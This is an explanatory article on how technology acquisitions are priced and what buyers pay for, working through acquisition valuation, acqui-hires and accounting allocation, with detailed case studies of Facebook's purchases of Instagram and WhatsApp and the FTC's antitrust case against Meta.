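# What AI-era technology acquisitions buy: talent, users, data and compute since Instagram and WhatsApp

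## What a buyer pays for in a technology company

Large technology companies often buy startups, which are young companies usually funded by venture capital. Some of these acquisitions cost billions of dollars even though the startup has hardly any revenue. In those cases, the buyer may want the startup's users, staff, software, data or access to computer chips, or it may want to keep a competitor from buying it.

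The usual account is that technology buyers have shifted from acquiring users to acquiring talent. The stock examples of buying users are Facebook's purchases of the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In AI, some large firms now license a company's technology and hire its leading staff instead of buying the company. S&P Global's *It's Not What You Acquire, It's Who You Acquire* (2025) calls talent "the new currency". Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* concluded that the year's AI deals were less about operating companies and more about talent and infrastructure. Deloitte likewise describes buyers racing for talent, intellectual property and the machinery for inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

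Buying technology companies for their people is an old practice. An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In 2010, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "We buy companies to get excellent people". Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012), published four months after Facebook announced the Instagram deal, described many startup purchases as "more about HR than IP". *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) quotes Zuckerberg's remark as the best-known statement of the motive. It also cites a count by Chatterji and Patro of 98 technology acqui-hires between 2009 and 2013. The average deal brought in about six workers, and most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. Paying billions for a company's people may be new, but testing that requires separating what buyers paid for staff from what they paid for other assets.

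### The highest and the lowest acceptable price

A rational buyer has a ceiling, which is the sum of what the purchase is worth to it:

highest price = standalone value + synergy + defensive value − cost of integration

Suppose a hypothetical startup makes software for transcribing meetings, and its buyer sells office software to millions of firms. Standalone value is what the startup would be worth if it stayed independent, say $2 billion. Synergy is the extra profit the buyer can make only by combining the startup with what it already owns. Selling transcription to the buyer's existing customers adds $3 billion. Defensive value is the loss the buyer avoids by keeping the startup from competing with it or joining a rival. A rival office suite with good transcription would cost this buyer $1.5 billion. Merging the two firms' systems and staff costs $0.5 billion. The most the buyer can pay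 without losing money on the deal is therefore 2 + 3 + 1.5 − 0.5, or $6 billion.

The finance scholar Alfred Rappaport gives a shorter version, standalone value plus synergies, and an equivalent one, the value of the combined firm minus the value of the buyer on its own. The second version shows where defensive value comes from. If the buyer is worth $100 billion today but would be worth $98.5 billion once a rival owned the startup, the figure to subtract is $98.5 billion. The second version also shows a risk of double counting, because some of the startup's standalone profit may come from customers it would win from this buyer, and the merged company can serve those customers only once.

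The lowest price a seller will accept, its floor, is the value of its best alternative. Often the alternative is to stay independent, but a credible offer from another buyer raises the floor, and an owner who doubts the company's prospects or cannot raise money may accept less than an outsider's estimate of its standalone value. Rappaport stresses that the seller's own view sets the floor, whatever the buyer thinks. Suppose another firm has offered our startup $2.5 billion. Any price between $2.5 billion and $6 billion then leaves both sides better off, and splitting the $3.5 billion gain evenly gives a price of $4.25 billion. *Taking control of a company*, a corporate finance textbook chapter, likewise describes negotiation as dividing the expected synergies.

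Rival bids change how the buyer and seller divide the gain. According to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, the winner in theory needs to offer only a dollar more than the next highest bidder. If the other firm would pay at most $5 billion, competition pushes the price just past $5 billion, and our buyer keeps less than $1 billion of the gain.

A buyer's maximum price falls if it can get some of the same benefit more cheaply another way. If the buyer could license the transcription technology for $1 billion and so earn $2 billion of the synergy, it would be $1 billion better off without buying the company. The purchase has to beat that gain, so the most the buyer should pay falls from $6 billion to $5 billion.

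Buyers sometimes pay far more than a company is worth to them. When Eastman Kodak bought the drug maker Sterling in 1988 for $5.1 billion, it paid $2.1 billion more than Sterling's market value of a month earlier. Within days, Kodak's own market value fell by $2.2 billion, which Rappaport reads as a sign that investors expected no synergy at all. He warns that managers justify such premiums with labels like "strategic fit" when they cannot quantify the benefit. He accepts that a purchase that looks too expensive by itself can make sense as part of a larger strategy, provided the whole strategy pays off.

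### Why one price fits several motives

The ceiling is a sum, so different combinations of values can produce the same ceiling. Here are three invented startups, with figures in billions of dollars. The first is the transcription company, the second has a weak product and a remarkable team, and the third is a small but dangerous competitor.

| Startup | Standalone value | Synergy | Defensive value | Integration cost | Ceiling |
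|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful product | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Remarkable team | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Dangerous competitor | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

If each seller has another offer of $2.5 billion and splits the gain evenly with its buyer, all three companies sell for $4.25 billion, so someone who knows only the price cannot distinguish them.

Competition authorities have the same difficulty. Germany and Austria require firms to notify some mergers based on price, above €400 million and €200 million respectively, if the target does significant business in the country. The two authorities' joint *Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds for Mandatory Pre-merger Notification* (BWB, 2018) treats a high price for a company with little turnover as a frequent sign of great competitive potential. Such a price is a reasonable trigger for an investigation, but buying the remarkable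 team in the table would trigger one too. The guidance itself notes that prices often exceed a company's standalone value because of the buyer's private plans for it.

OECD's *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions and Merger Control* (2020) advises investigators to begin with the reason for the deal. They should ask which of the target's strengths are valuable on their own, which depend on the buyer's other products, and how many other firms could use the target in the same way. They should give more weight to documents written before the deal than to explanations offered afterwards. Even so, the OECD doubts that anyone can value companies with little turnover very precisely.

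Payment in shares makes the figure even less clear. Rappaport imagines a buyer whose managers think it is worth $150 million, although its stock market value is $90 million. They want to buy a company that is worth $45 million to them. With 10 million shares outstanding, they could issue 5 million new ones and report a price of $45 million. If the managers are right about their own company's value, they have overpaid by $20 million.

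### What there is to buy

A service's existing users are worth most where there is a network effect, meaning that the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This is because a newcomer with better software still lacks those users. Talent means skilled staff and their habit of working together, which a buyer cannot own because staff can resign.

Proprietary data is data that its owner can keep others from using. It can be copied, so an owner can license it to one firm and still have it. Compute means the chips used to train and run AI models, and time on those chips. A company can own the chips or hold a contract to rent them. A product is working software with its code, brand and perhaps paying customers.

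A startup usually combines these assets. Its users generate the data, and its product stops improving if the engineers leave. A buyer may pay for one asset and shut down the rest, so a product's later fate is weak evidence of how much the buyer valued it.

### Build, hire, license or buy

A firm that wants one of these things has cheaper options than buying a company. Thinkers50's *Laurence Capron on Build, Borrow or Buy* summarises the questions that strategy professors Laurence Capron and Will Mitchell would have the firm ask. The first is whether its own resources are relevant enough to develop the thing internally. If they aren't, the next is whether a licence or an alliance could supply it. Buying is for cases that need a broad and deep relationship with whoever holds the resource.

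Rappaport estimates that entering a market takes weeks or months by acquisition and typically years by internal development. Buying a company can also cost less than competing for market share, and a proven business carries less risk than a new one. Licensing is quick, but the licensor stays independent and may also supply competitors.

In an acqui-hire, the buyer pays a startup's investors to get its engineers, even though the engineers are free to leave and join the buyer directly. For *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) interviewed founders, investors and lawyers in Silicon Valley, where California law makes it easy to change employers. They concluded that social norms explain most of the preference for buying, because a firm that hires away a startup's staff risks informal punishment from people it will need again. Tax treatment also favors acquisition, as do patents, which belong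 to the company and do not leave with the engineers.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues find the older explanations incomplete because firms regularly hire whole teams directly and buyers break up more than a fifth of the teams they acquire. Their own explanation is monopsony power, which an employer has when it faces little competition for workers. For example, an engineer might be worth 10 to the large firm and 8 to her startup. She values the startup's way of working at 1, and the lowest wage she could be paid is 2. If the large firm tries to poach her, the startup will bid up to 8. The large firm must therefore pay 9 to match that bid and compensate her for leaving a way of working she prefers, so it gains 1.

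If the large firm instead buys the startup first, the owners accept 6, because they would have made 8 − 2 = 6 by keeping the engineer. With no rival employer, she gets a wage of 2 instead of the 9 that a bidding war would have brought her. The large firm spends 6 + 2 = 8 in all and gains 2.

The result depends on very few employers being able to make full use of an employee's skills. The employee in the model also owns no shares in the startup, so the model fits ordinary engineers better than founders, who receive part of the purchase price. Still, it suggests that buying a company for its talent can harm competition, because the buyer may be paying partly to remove another employer.

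Buying a whole company makes most sense when the input is scarce and hard to separate from the company. International accounting rules have a usable test of scarcity, though they use it only to decide whether a set of assets amounts to a business. IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 3 Business Combinations* tests whether a working process is "unique or scarce", or whether replacing it would take significant cost, effort or delay. Ordinary programmers and rentable computers fail that test in normal times. A large network of users usually passes, and a buyer cannot hire it away from the company.

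Scarcity also helps the seller. Teaching slides from NYU Stern include the question of which of the two firms is indispensable for the synergy. If a dozen companies could profit from the same team, its owners can make them bid against one another and keep most of the gain. A buyer can hold out for a low price if it is the only company with the customers to make a product profitable.

### How accountants divide the price

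The buyer's accounts after a purchase closes are among the few places where an outsider can see how the price breaks down. In a step called purchase price allocation, the buyer divides the price among the acquired business's identifiable assets, its debts and goodwill. Under the American rules in Deloitte's *1.1 Summary of Accounting for Business Combinations*, the buyer measures most assets and debts at fair value, roughly what they would fetch in an ordinary sale. Goodwill is the rest of the price, which the buyer calculates by subtraction rather than measuring directly.

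Suppose $0.45 billion of the transcription startup's $4.25 billion price goes to staff only if they stay for three years. The accountants first subtract this retention pay, leaving a recorded price of $3.8 billion. They value the software at $0.6 billion, customer contracts at $0.3 billion, the brand at $0.1 billion and cash at $0.2 billion, then subtract debts of $0.2 billion to get $1 billion of net identifiable assets. The other $2.8 billion, nearly three quarters of the recorded price, is goodwill.

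An asset is identifiable if it arises from a contract or other legal right, or if the buyer could sell or license it separately. A customer list usually qualifies, unless confidentiality terms forbid passing it on. Users who pay little or nothing and can leave at any time may not qualify, as Mercer Capital's *Facebook, WhatsApp, and Value Allocation* notes about WhatsApp. The workforce never qualifies when a company buys a business. The international standard includes its value in goodwill, and RSM's *A guide to accounting for business combinations* confirms that American practice doesn't record it as a separate asset either.

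A buyer that acquires a technology only to keep it from others must still record it at what it would be worth in ordinary use, so any extra it paid for this defensive value is also recorded as goodwill. Goodwill therefore combines what the buyer paid for free users, talented staff, synergy and the removal of a rival, which makes a large goodwill figure poor evidence for any one of them.

Retention pay is more informative. The American rule, set out in Deloitte's *6.2 Assessing Whether a Transaction Is Separate From the Business Combination*, requires buyers to account for payment for future services separately from the purchase. Under the international standard, a payment that the recipient automatically loses by leaving counts as pay, even if the contract lists it as part of the price. If sellers who stay on receive more per share than sellers who leave, the difference is probably pay too.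 The buyer records all this as a staff cost, so the price in the newspapers can differ from the price in the accounts.

A large payment that depends on people staying shows that the buyer feared losing them, but it does not prove that they were the main thing it was buying. In an example from the accounting firm PwC, a buyer pays the former owners over three years if they stay, because it needs their help to hand over the business.

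Buyers that follow international accounting rules may eventually have to disclose more. According to a staff paper from the IFRS Foundation, the International Accounting Standards Board proposed in March 2024 that companies publish figures for the synergies they expect from a purchase. For some of the larger deals, they would also disclose their main objectives and whether they later met them. The board discussed the plan again on 23 September 2026 but was not asked for a decision, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Goodwill and Impairment*.

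## Users and networks: Instagram and WhatsApp

In April 2012 Instagram had about 30 million users, 13 employees and no revenue. Any price had to be based on a forecast of how many people would use the app and how much revenue each would bring in.

### From a user count to a price

An app that lives on advertising earns more from people who spend more time on it. A buyer can forecast each year with two sums and then add up the years:

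users = last year's users × (1 − share who leave) + new users

profit per user = hours spent × ads per hour × price per ad − cost of serving the user

value today = the sum, over future years, of users × profit per user ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years from now

The discount rate is the yearly return the buyer wants for waiting and taking the risk. At 15%, a dollar of profit five years away is worth about 50 cents today. A careful buyer also subtracts the cost of attracting new users, and costs that don't depend on the number of users, such as head-office staff.

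A hypothetical photo app has 30 million users and no revenue. A tenth of its users leave each year, and serving each user costs $1 a year. The owner shows no ads in the first year, then adds them gradually. In the fifth year, a typical user spends 50 hours on the app and sees ten ads an hour at half a cent each, bringing in $2.50 in revenue. The buyer expects the app to be worth ten times its yearly profit at that point.

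| Year | New users (millions) | Total users (millions) | Ad revenue per user | Profit ($ millions) | Value today at 15% ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 60 | $0 | −60 | −52 |
| 2 | 36 | 90 | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 29 | 110 | $1.50 | 55 | 36 |
| 4 | 21 | 120 | $2.00 | 120 | 69 |
| 5 | 12 | 120 | $2.50 | 180 | 89 |
| Worth of the app after year 5 | | | | 1,800 | 895 |

The total is $1.04 billion, or about $35 for each of the app's 30 million current users. If nobody new ever joined, the same calculation would give only $140 million. The other $900 million comes from people who have not signed up yet, so price per user is useful for comparing deals but is a poor description of what the buyer is paying for. If a fifth of users left each year instead of a tenth, and the same number of new people joined, the value would drop to about $770 million.

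Investors use rougher measures of the same things. Jihoon Rim, a former chief executive of the Korean internet company Kakao, listed them as scale, growth and engagement at a 2025 antitrust trial over both of Facebook's purchases (May, 2025, *WhatsApp's founders must 'face reality,' US FTC expert says in Meta trial*). He measured engagement by dividing the number of people who use an app on a given day by the number who use it in a month. A high ratio suggests that people spend time on the app and are unlikely to drop it.

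Instagram did well on all three. Rim's slides for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, show that it grew from 1.4 million users in January 2011 to 24.5 million in February 2012, with 64% of monthly users active daily. WhatsApp's share was 71% worldwide.

Revenue per user is usually the weakest estimate in valuing a young app, because the app may never have shown an ad. Evidence from Facebook suggests that ads reduce use only slightly, at least when people can scroll past them. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the antitrust case, Judge James Boasberg cited an experiment in which Facebook users who were shown no ads spent only 7% more time on it. So an owner who worries that ads will drive people away can grow the audience first and add ads later without losing much of it.

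### Why a network is hard to copy

Suppose a woman has 50 friends on a photo app, and a rival launches a copy with better filters. If she moves, she gets the filters but loses the 50 people who look at her pictures. Each of her friends has the same problem. They might all prefer the new app if they moved together, but nobody can organise the move. A few engineers could have copied the original Instagram, which was a photo editor with a feed attached, but their copy would have started with no users.

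A buyer cannot easily assemble such a network piece by piece. If two companies each owned a random half of a network's users, about half of the friendships would be between users of different companies, and neither company would have them. Advertising has a similar weakness because the users it attracts may not know one another. Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, testified that companies can effectively buy users with marketing money but that those users don't always stay. He said Instagram had gained its first 24 million users with almost no marketing.

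This protection is limited because people can keep several apps on one phone, and a messaging service can use the phone's address book to connect them with people they already know. WhatsApp used the address book this way and grew from 265 million monthly users in June 2013 to 460 million in February 2014, although Facebook already had its own messaging app. A network protects its owner well against a copy but much less against an app that gives people a different reason to open it, as Instagram later found with TikTok.

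### Instagram: $33 a user, then $24

Facebook (2012) announced on April 9 that it would pay approximately $1 billion in cash and shares for Instagram, or about $33 a user. Most of that was in shares, and Facebook's stock fell after its market debut in May. Bloomberg (2024) puts the price at closing at $715 million, or about $24 for each of the April users. Facebook already had plenty of engineers who could build a photo app but no other network like Instagram, so the price per user is more informative than the announced price per employee, $77 million for each of 13 people.

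Zuckerberg's stated reasons for buying Instagram were mostly about the product. He wrote that Facebook was for sharing photos with friends and family, Instagram was for sharing them with people who had similar interests, and the two complemented each other. Facebook would learn from Instagram's features and lend it engineers and infrastructure. He also called it the first time Facebook had acquired a product and company "with so many users", and said he didn't plan many more such purchases, "if any at all". In emails from the time, which became evidence in the antitrust case, he also gave removing a possible rival as a motive.

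### WhatsApp: working backwards from $19 billion

Twenty-two months later, Facebook (2014) agreed to pay about $16 billion in cash and shares for WhatsApp, plus $3 billion in shares that founders and employees would receive over four years. The service had 450 million monthly users and was adding more than a million a day. The usual figure of $42 a user includes these additional shares. Without them, the price is about $36 a user, close to what Facebook had offered per user for Instagram.

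Facebook's official reasons for buying WhatsApp were to bring "connectivity and utility" to the world and to speed up growth at both companies. Zuckerberg was more direct about the value of scale, saying that WhatsApp was on its way to a billion people and that services that get there "are all incredibly valuable".

WhatsApp's value did not come from its income. In 2013 it had revenue of $10.2 million and lost about $138 million. Kevin Hearle, an FTC analyst, calculated its revenue at 3.6 cents per user. The app charged some users $1 a year, and its co-founder Brian Acton kept a note on his desk that began "No Ads! No Games!"

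Facebook's directors saw a valuation that ran the usual calculation in reverse. Hearle's slides for the FTC reproduce it. The calculation starts with the price and asks what WhatsApp would have to become by 2024 to justify it:

1. An investment of $19 billion that earns 10% a year for ten years must grow to 19 × 1.1^10, or about $49 billion.
2. If investors then value the company at 12 times its yearly revenue, it needs revenue of about $4.1 billion.
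3. With 2 billion users, that comes to $2.05 per user per year.

The directors also saw how much the revenue WhatsApp would need per user depended on the assumptions. It would need $1.23 per user with 2.5 billion users and a valuation of 16 times revenue, but $4.11 with 1.5 billion users and a valuation of 8 times revenue. For comparison, the Japanese messaging app LINE was earning $2.17 per user and Facebook $6.81.

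Although a target of $2.05 looks modest beside those figures, it was 57 times what WhatsApp had earned per user in 2013. Only about 5% of WhatsApp's users were in the United States, where advertisers pay the most, and LINE made its money from games and other extras that WhatsApp's founders had ruled out. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the same presentation listed as a risk that WhatsApp had no plans to make money from its users "for years".

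The method starts from the price, so a board can't use it to judge whether $19 billion is a good price, only to work out what they would have to believe to justify paying it. The accounting firm KPMG, working for Facebook, later valued WhatsApp on its own at $8.1 billion as of the day of the announcement. On that estimate, Facebook paid a premium of $10.9 billion, or 135%. Hearle called the board's valuation non-standard, and Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) disputes that it overpaid, according to MLex. Synergy and defensive value might justify the premium, but the board's calculation explicitly left out synergies, so it can't be used to check whether they were worth $10.9 billion. The whole deal came to 11% of Facebook's market value.

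### Separate apps, shared machinery

Facebook promised to leave both apps alone. In 2012 Zuckerberg said that Instagram would grow independently and that its users could still post to other social networks and follow people who were not their Facebook friends. WhatsApp would keep its brand and its Mountain View headquarters, and Facebook would keep running Messenger alongside it.

Facebook had a good commercial reason for keeping Instagram separate. Many people used Instagram because it was not Facebook, and had chosen a different set of people to follow there. Merging the two lists would have saved some engineering but might have driven away the users Facebook had just paid for. Each departure makes a network less useful to those who remain, so a clumsy merger could have lost Facebook far more users than the first to leave. The plan Facebook's directors saw for WhatsApp kept its operations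 "relatively unchanged" while Facebook supplied recruiting, legal work, finance and infrastructure, which users never see.

Instagram and WhatsApp have stayed separate products for longer than the people who ran them stayed independent. Instagram moved from Amazon's servers to Facebook's. Its founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, left in 2018. In 2020 Facebook connected Instagram's private messages to Messenger, a step towards merging the two products, but it removed the connection at the end of 2023.

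WhatsApp's founders left sooner. Acton left in 2017 over privacy and advertising, giving up shares worth about $800 million, a figure he confirmed at the trial, according to Celebrity Net Worth. His co-founder Jan Koum followed in 2018, ending the founders' control about four years after the acquisition. By then WhatsApp had dropped its $1 fee and begun sharing some data with Facebook. Meta introduced ads in 2025, eleven years after the acquisition, placing them in the Updates tab and away from people's chats. Both apps still have their own names and accounts, but Meta now appoints their heads and decides how they make money.

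### What the purchases returned

Instagram paid for itself many times over. Its advertising revenue was $11.3 billion in 2018 and $17.9 billion in 2019, according to court filings reported by Social Media Today. It reached $32.4 billion in 2021, or 27% of Meta's sales. Meta does not regularly publish Instagram's revenue, so later figures are estimates. The research firm WARC expects Meta to earn $240 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Brand Berries' *Meta To Earn $240bn From Advertising In 2026*. CMOtech gives Instagram's share of that forecast as 40%, or about $96 billion.

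*Instagram hits 3 billion monthly users* (Bose, 2025) reported that the app passed that mark in 2025. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said it had reached 2 billion daily users. With $96 billion in annual revenue and 3 billion monthly users, Instagram now brings in about $32 per user each year, almost exactly the one-time price per user that Facebook offered in 2012.

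This revenue overstates the return on the purchase, partly because it is counted before costs. Meta also sells Instagram's ads through a system it built for Facebook, and people would otherwise have spent some of their Instagram time on Facebook, seeing Meta's ads there. But at a price of $715 million, the purchase would still be profitable even after large deductions for these factors.

WhatsApp is a harder case. The journalist Alex Heath reported that Zuckerberg said of the purchase at the trial, "I'd do it again", and pointed out that WhatsApp had nearly 3 billion users, when the board had been told to expect 2 billion by 2024. But the revenue forecast was too high, or at least too early. WhatsApp's paid messaging, which charges businesses for contacting customers, passed a rate of $2 billion a year only in the last quarter of 2025, according to CXM's *Meta Is Training Its Apps to Sell,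 Serve, and Convert*.

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported $1 billion of non-advertising revenue from its apps, with WhatsApp's paid messaging and subscriptions driving most of the growth. Even if all of it came from WhatsApp, that would be $4 billion a year at that rate, or about $1.33 per user. The board's calculation required $4.1 billion by 2024, or about $5 billion by 2026 at the same 10% return and multiple.

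The calculation also leaves out WhatsApp's earlier losses. By Hearle's figures, its direct costs exceeded its revenue by a total of $7.6 billion from 2015 to 2019. Meta earns more from WhatsApp than WhatsApp's own revenue shows, because businesses buy ads on Facebook and Instagram that open a WhatsApp chat. But even the largest share of this ad revenue that Hearle tried crediting to WhatsApp reduced the losses through 2019 by less than $100 million. The ad revenue has grown quickly since, and rose 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to MediaNews4U's *Meta's Q3 Results Highlight WhatsApp's Rising Role in Revenue Mix* (2025). How good the purchase looks now depends largely on how much of this revenue one thinks Facebook and Instagram would have earned without WhatsApp.

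Ads in WhatsApp's Status feature have not yet launched worldwide, so the financial return on WhatsApp may improve. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Meta as a whole had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day.

### How much of the old network is left

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend only 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from their friends, compared with 17% on Facebook. They spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which are short videos made by strangers and selected by an algorithm. Within two years, content from friends lost over a third of its share of users' time, and Reels more than tripled its own.

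Boasberg gave six reasons. Smartphones made it easy to keep up with friends in group chats. Faster and cheaper mobile data let people watch video anywhere. AI became good at finding videos each person would like. Friend lists filled up over time with people from old jobs and summer camps. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built an app around these changes, and Meta copied it with Reels in 2020. Finally, people grew less willing to post in public, which left Instagram with fewer friends' posts to show.

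If friends hold so little of people's attention, the network Facebook bought may have become a video service that anyone with a good algorithm could have built. There is good support for this view. TikTok reached 170 million Americans a month without first building a network of their friends, and the 30 million users Instagram had in 2012 would make up at most 1% of its users now.

But the 7% share of viewing time doesn't measure the full value of Instagram's network. It covers only friends, and Instagram has always let people follow others too, such as photographers, celebrities and shops. Zuckerberg's 2012 announcement described it as a place to share with people who had the same interests. Many users now send videos to friends in private messages instead of posting them, so they still need their friends on the app.

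Advertising revenue has also shifted more slowly than users' attention. *Instagram to make up more than half of Meta's US ad revenue* (Sriram, 2024) cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that Instagram would earn 53.7% of its 2024 advertising revenue from its main feed and another 24.6% from Stories, which are temporary posts largely from people a user knows or follows. The main feed's share is weaker evidence than Stories' that the old network still brings in revenue, since only 5% of what people see in the feed now comes from friends.

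Instagram's network of people following one another brought in $11.3 billion in 2018, about 16 times what Facebook had paid for the company. This was before Reels existed and in the year TikTok reached the United States. The network later gave Reels an enormous audience from its first day. Most of Instagram's revenue in 2026 probably depends on things Meta has built since the 2012 purchase, including its recommendation and advertising systems, but the purchase put Meta in a position to build them.

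WhatsApp's network has stayed more intact than Instagram's, though it earns far less. People still open WhatsApp to reach specific people they know, and the move from public posts to group chats has made that more common.

### The purchases that failed

Other buyers paid for users with much the same reasoning and lost nearly all the money they spent. In 2005, News Corporation paid $580 million for the company that owned Myspace, then the most exciting social network in the United States, and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. AOL paid $850 million in 2008 for Bebo, which had some 40 million members, or about $21 per member, and sold it two years later, reportedly for less than $10 million. Yahoo bought the blogging site Tumblr for $1.1 billion in 2013, and a later owner reportedly sold it for less than $3 million.

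The worked example above treats the share of people who leave as a fixed number, and these failures show why that is wrong. On a network, people leave because other people have left. When a Myspace user's friends went to Facebook, Myspace became less useful to her even if the site itself hadn't changed. This effect protects a growing network from competitors, but it also makes a shrinking network very hard to save. A buyer who puts 10% into the formula is assuming that departures won't lead to more departures.

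Facebook could not have known with any confidence that its purchases would turn out differently from Myspace. Fast growth and daily use were good signs, but Myspace had also been growing fast when News Corporation bought it. Rim testified that both apps were "highly likely to be successful" on their own, but he was speaking more than a decade later, as an expert for the side that wanted to break up Meta. Facebook did have some advantages over a newspaper and television company. It already ran a social network, and it could afford to wait years for revenue from WhatsApp.

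A buyer does not have to be confident of success if the price is low enough. Suppose that in 2012 a successful Instagram would have been worth $20 billion to Facebook and a failed one nothing. At $1 billion, the purchase made sense if the chance of success was better than one in twenty, and given Instagram's record by then, it surely was. WhatsApp, at $19 billion, left far less room for error. If it had an even chance of failing as Myspace did, it would have had to be worth $38 billion in success to justify the price.

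## Buying a possible rival

Defensive value can help to justify a price as high as WhatsApp's, especially when the buyer already dominates its market.

### Why a dominant firm can outbid others

Suppose a dominant firm expects profits worth $10 billion if nobody challenges it, and a startup is about to enter its market. Competition would push prices down, leaving the dominant firm with $6 billion and the startup with $2 billion. An investor who planned to keep the startup competing would pay at most $2 billion for it. The dominant firm would pay up to $4 billion, because it would lose that much to competition. It could win with a bid just over $2 billion and still be almost $2 billion better off than if the startup had competed.

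The whole $4 billion is defensive value, and adding the startup's own $2 billion would count the same customers twice. If the two companies competed, they would earn only $8 billion together, so a purchase that prevents competition adds $2 billion of profit, mostly at customers' expense. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published a version of this argument in 1982, about monopolists that patent inventions before their rivals can.

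The dominant firm can outbid the investor even when the startup is unlikely to become a serious competitor. If the chance is one in ten, the investor's highest bid falls to $200 million and the dominant firm's to $400 million.

The established firm loses this advantage if other startups could easily take the target's place, because after buying one rival it would face another. The advantage also shrinks when several established firms share the threatened profits. If two firms would each lose $2 billion, neither can outbid the investor on the basis of protecting its own profits, and each would prefer that the other buy the startup.

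### What Facebook's executives wrote

Facebook's internal emails show that its executives saw Instagram as a possible rival. The US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the FTC's evidence in a pre-trial opinion in November 2024. Facebook had designed its service for desktop computers, and users complained that its phone app was slow and crashed. In 2011 Zuckerberg worried that Instagram could easily copy Facebook's features. In February 2012 he suggested paying about $500 million for Instagram because it had a very good camera and a photo-sharing network, and Facebook had neither. He found the prospect of falling far behind "really scary".

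Zuckerberg also discussed the purchase with his finance chief, David Ebersman, who suggested that one reason could be to "neutralize a competitor". Zuckerberg agreed that this was one of his motives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. Another was to improve Facebook by adding features Instagram had invented, though he added that Facebook already understood them and would copy them within 12 to 24 months anyway. "[W]hat we're really buying is time," he wrote. A new competitor would need a year or more to reach Instagram's size, and by then Facebook would have the same features.

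This reasoning weakens the case that Facebook was paying mainly for Instagram's features, which it could have had without buying the company. The purchase gave Facebook an earlier start and one fewer rival. The earlier start also had some ordinary commercial value, since Facebook would own a good photo app a year or two sooner.

By April, Zuckerberg thought Instagram might be worth $1 billion, twice its valuation in its latest funding round, because it was "pretty threatening". A Facebook engineer had also warned that a company like Apple could use Instagram to get into social networking. Facebook was building a competing app, Facebook Camera. Zuckerberg urged his staff to finish it quickly, but after agreeing to buy Instagram, he pushed to scale it back or cancel it.

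Facebook feared that WhatsApp might grow into a social network, as several messaging apps in Asia had by 2012. In February 2013 Zuckerberg told Facebook's directors that the biggest competitive danger was a company that built a messaging app for small groups and then turned it into a social network. Another executive wrote that this possibility kept him awake every night. Zuckerberg wanted to use acquisitions to build a "competitive moat" around Facebook's mobile and advertising businesses.

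Facebook also worried about who else might buy WhatsApp. Google had been trying to buy it since at least 2010, and one Google presentation discussed turning the app into a mobile social network. The Chinese company Tencent was interested too. In April 2012 Zuckerberg was willing to pay $1 billion for WhatsApp and believed that it had already turned down a large offer from Google. Less than two years later, Facebook paid $19 billion. WhatsApp's rapid growth explains some of the increase, but renewed interest from Google also prompted Facebook to bid.

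### How far the emails settle the motive

At the trial in April 2025, Zuckerberg said he had written many of the emails early in his thinking and that they didn't capture the full scope of his interest. He explained that Facebook was building a camera app and he thought Instagram's was better, "so I wanted to buy them" (Witte, 2025, *Resurfaced email reveals Mark Zuckerberg considered selling Instagram six years ago*). He said the FTC's lawyer had mischaracterised the message about neutralising a competitor. He also told the court he had bought Instagram and WhatsApp because he saw value in them (AP, 2025).

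Both explanations can be true, because a better photo app is also a bigger threat to its rivals. The emails are strong evidence that Facebook paid partly to protect itself from a competitor, since Zuckerberg wrote them before the deal and had no reason to exaggerate the threat when writing to his finance chief. They don't show how much of the $1 billion was for that protection.

They are also weaker evidence that the threat was real. Zuckerberg named Path, along with Instagram, as an app that could become "very disruptive to us", but Path had only 2 million users in April 2012 and closed in 2018. WhatsApp had just 6.9 million monthly users in the United States in April 2013, so it would have needed to grow enormously and add new features to challenge Facebook there. Meta's lawyers dismissed the FTC's account of WhatsApp as fanciful.

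The evidence on Instagram is better. Its co-founder Kevin Systrom testified that it could have succeeded alone and added video and private messages without Facebook's resources. Fortune reported that under cross-examination he accepted that its growth "could have gone either way" but maintained that failure was unlikely. Meta replied that Instagram was a tiny startup with repeated outages and no plan to make money, and that it owed its later success to Meta's investment.

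### What the court decided

The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp at the time and let both go ahead. It sued in 2020, arguing that Facebook had used them to protect a monopoly. To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta holds monopoly power and that Meta gained or kept that power by means other than fair competition. On 18 November 2025, Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta solely because the FTC had not proved that the company holds monopoly power.

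The statute that lets the FTC seek an injunction covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The US District Court for the District of Columbia therefore required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012 or WhatsApp in 2014.

The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which meant Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, partly because people turned to them when they couldn't use Meta's apps. With both included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spend on these apps. Without YouTube, Meta's share was still at most 54%, and courts have rarely found a monopoly at a share below about 65%.

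Boasberg did not decide why Facebook bought either app, or whether the purchases harmed competition. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market in dispute, so he left it out of his analysis. In his 2024 opinion, he had accepted that the emails and other evidence could persuade a reasonable judge that Instagram and WhatsApp were threats, but he was deciding only whether to hold a trial.

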